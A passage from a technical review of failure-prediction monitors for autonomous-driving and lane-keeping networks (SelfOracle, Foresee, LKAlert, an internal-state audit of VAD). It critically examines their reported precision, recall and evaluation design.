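| InterFuser | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| Transfuser | 21 | 23 | 28 |
| Both | 53 | 88 | 122 |

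On InterFuser, SelfOracle found twice as many collisions as random choice, so its high reconstruction errors did point to riskier moments. The comparison took place in sunny weather, so the autoencoder could not have been reacting to bad weather and may have responded to other vehicles in the picture instead. On Transfuser, SelfOracle was barely better than chance.

Naziri and colleagues describe SelfOracle as a state-of-the-art failure predictor and report that Foresee found 38% more collisions. The experiment fairly compares the two as ways to choose test clips, but not as monitors. The researchers did not score any alarms from SelfOracle, so the experiment has no recall or false alarm rate. Both methods ran on finished drives, and the simulator gave Foresee the exact positions of all road users, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors.

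The replays also swapped the nearest road user for another model or gave it a random steering angle, so the other vehicle may have caused some of the collisions. A monitor that is good at detecting when another car is close would score well here, even if it couldn't predict the driving network's mistakes.

SelfOracle had two other disadvantages in this setup. The researchers couldn't obtain the networks' original training images, so images familiar to the autoencoder may not have been familiar to the network. The autoencoder also had no access to the laser measurements. The comparison didn't include ThirdEye, so the results don't show how well attention maps would work in traffic.

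### Lane-keeping systems in production cars

Commercial lane-keeping assistance also fails, for example on worn markings or sharp curves. Outsiders have no access to the software, so they can't compute its attention maps. *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) presents LKAlert, a monitor that predicts such failures one to three seconds ahead from dash-cam images and data on the car's motion. The paper counts it as a failure when the system switches itself off or lets the car drift far from the centre of the lane.

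LKAlert is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Wang and Zhou trained it to output whether to warn the driver, and why. They also gave it the output of LaneNet, an older lane-detection network, as a stand-in for the car's hidden software. Unlike SelfOracle and ThirdEye, which learn only from normal driving, LKAlert learns from examples of failures.

On 1,000 test samples, of which 456 came from failures, the best version had a precision of 78% and a recall of 47%. That corresponds to about 213 correct warnings, 243 missed failures and 60 false alarms. Its F1 score was 59%, lower than the 63% it would have scored by raising an alarm on every sample.

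The 60 false alarms came from 544 normal samples, a rate of 11%. The frames are half a second apart, so on ordinary roads the model would give a false warning about every five seconds on average, though they would probably come in clusters. The model handles about two samples a second on a high-end graphics card.

Even this result may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers kept a frame from before a failure only if it already showed the features that caused the failure, so the test leaves out failures with no visible early sign. They also drew the test samples at random from the same collection as the training samples. They don't mention separating the samples by drive, so neighbouring frames from one incident could be in both sets.

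The most common explanations in their data were faded lane lines, hidden lane lines and low contrast between the lines and the road. Pixel-based autoencoders are likely to struggle with these conditions, because a worn line covers very little of the image and a road without clear markings may be easier to copy than one with them. There is less evidence about white-box monitors. Adding LaneNet's output to a mid-sized version of LKAlert barely helped, raising its accuracy from 67.5% to 68.9% and leaving its F1 score at 57%. But LaneNet is a different network from the one steering the car, so a manufacturer with access to its own system's internals might gain more.

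### When inputs and outputs beat internal states

The September 2026 audit by Advani and colleagues tested whether access to a network's internal states helps predict its errors at all. The car's motion, driving command and planned path together predicted large errors by VAD, the path-planning network, better than the network's internal planning states did. An error counted as large if the planned path was, on average, more than two metres from the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

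This definition favours a monitor that receives the planned path, because the error is calculated partly from that path. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depend on objects such a monitor had no information about.

| Failure of the planned path | Internal planning states | Motion, command and planned path |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 |
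| Touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| Comes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 |

Leaving the road is the closest match to lane-keeping, and the simpler inputs did better there too. For coming close to other road users, the two performed equally, and neither was very good.

In a combined test of large errors and collisions, the internal states scored 0.844. This was higher than the car's motion and command (0.753) or the planned path and command (0.815), but lower than the motion, command and planned path together (0.900). If the researchers had compared the internal states with only one of the weaker baselines, they would have concluded that internal access was necessary.

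This weakens one argument for ThirdEye. Its lead over SelfOracle on badly trained networks shows that it beats a monitor restricted to camera images, but not that a monitor needs the network's internals. A black-box monitor that used the steering angle and speed might have done as well. But the audit trained its monitors on examples of errors, which ThirdEye doesn't need, and it tested internal states, not gradients. An attention map might contain information that is hard to extract from those states.

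The autoencoder family does no better in the audit. The audit scored how unusual VAD's image features were, which predicted planning errors exactly at chance (0.500). A similar score for its bird's-eye view of the scene reached 0.526. These scores are not reconstruction errors, and the training and test drives came from the same dataset, so there may have been little unfamiliar to detect. Still, 31% of frames had planning errors, and unusual images didn't predict them.

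Advani and colleagues scored monitors on recorded drives in which VAD never controlled the car, so they couldn't see whether a bad plan would have led to a crash. But they found a problem that also applies to lane-keeping. The driving command alone scored 0.795 at predicting errors in the car's final direction, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Among sharply curved paths, every monitor was close to chance. A lane-keeping monitor could likewise score well by detecting heavy rain. To rule this out, researchers would have to score it only in heavy rain and check whether its alarms distinguish the bends the car fails to get round from those it manages.
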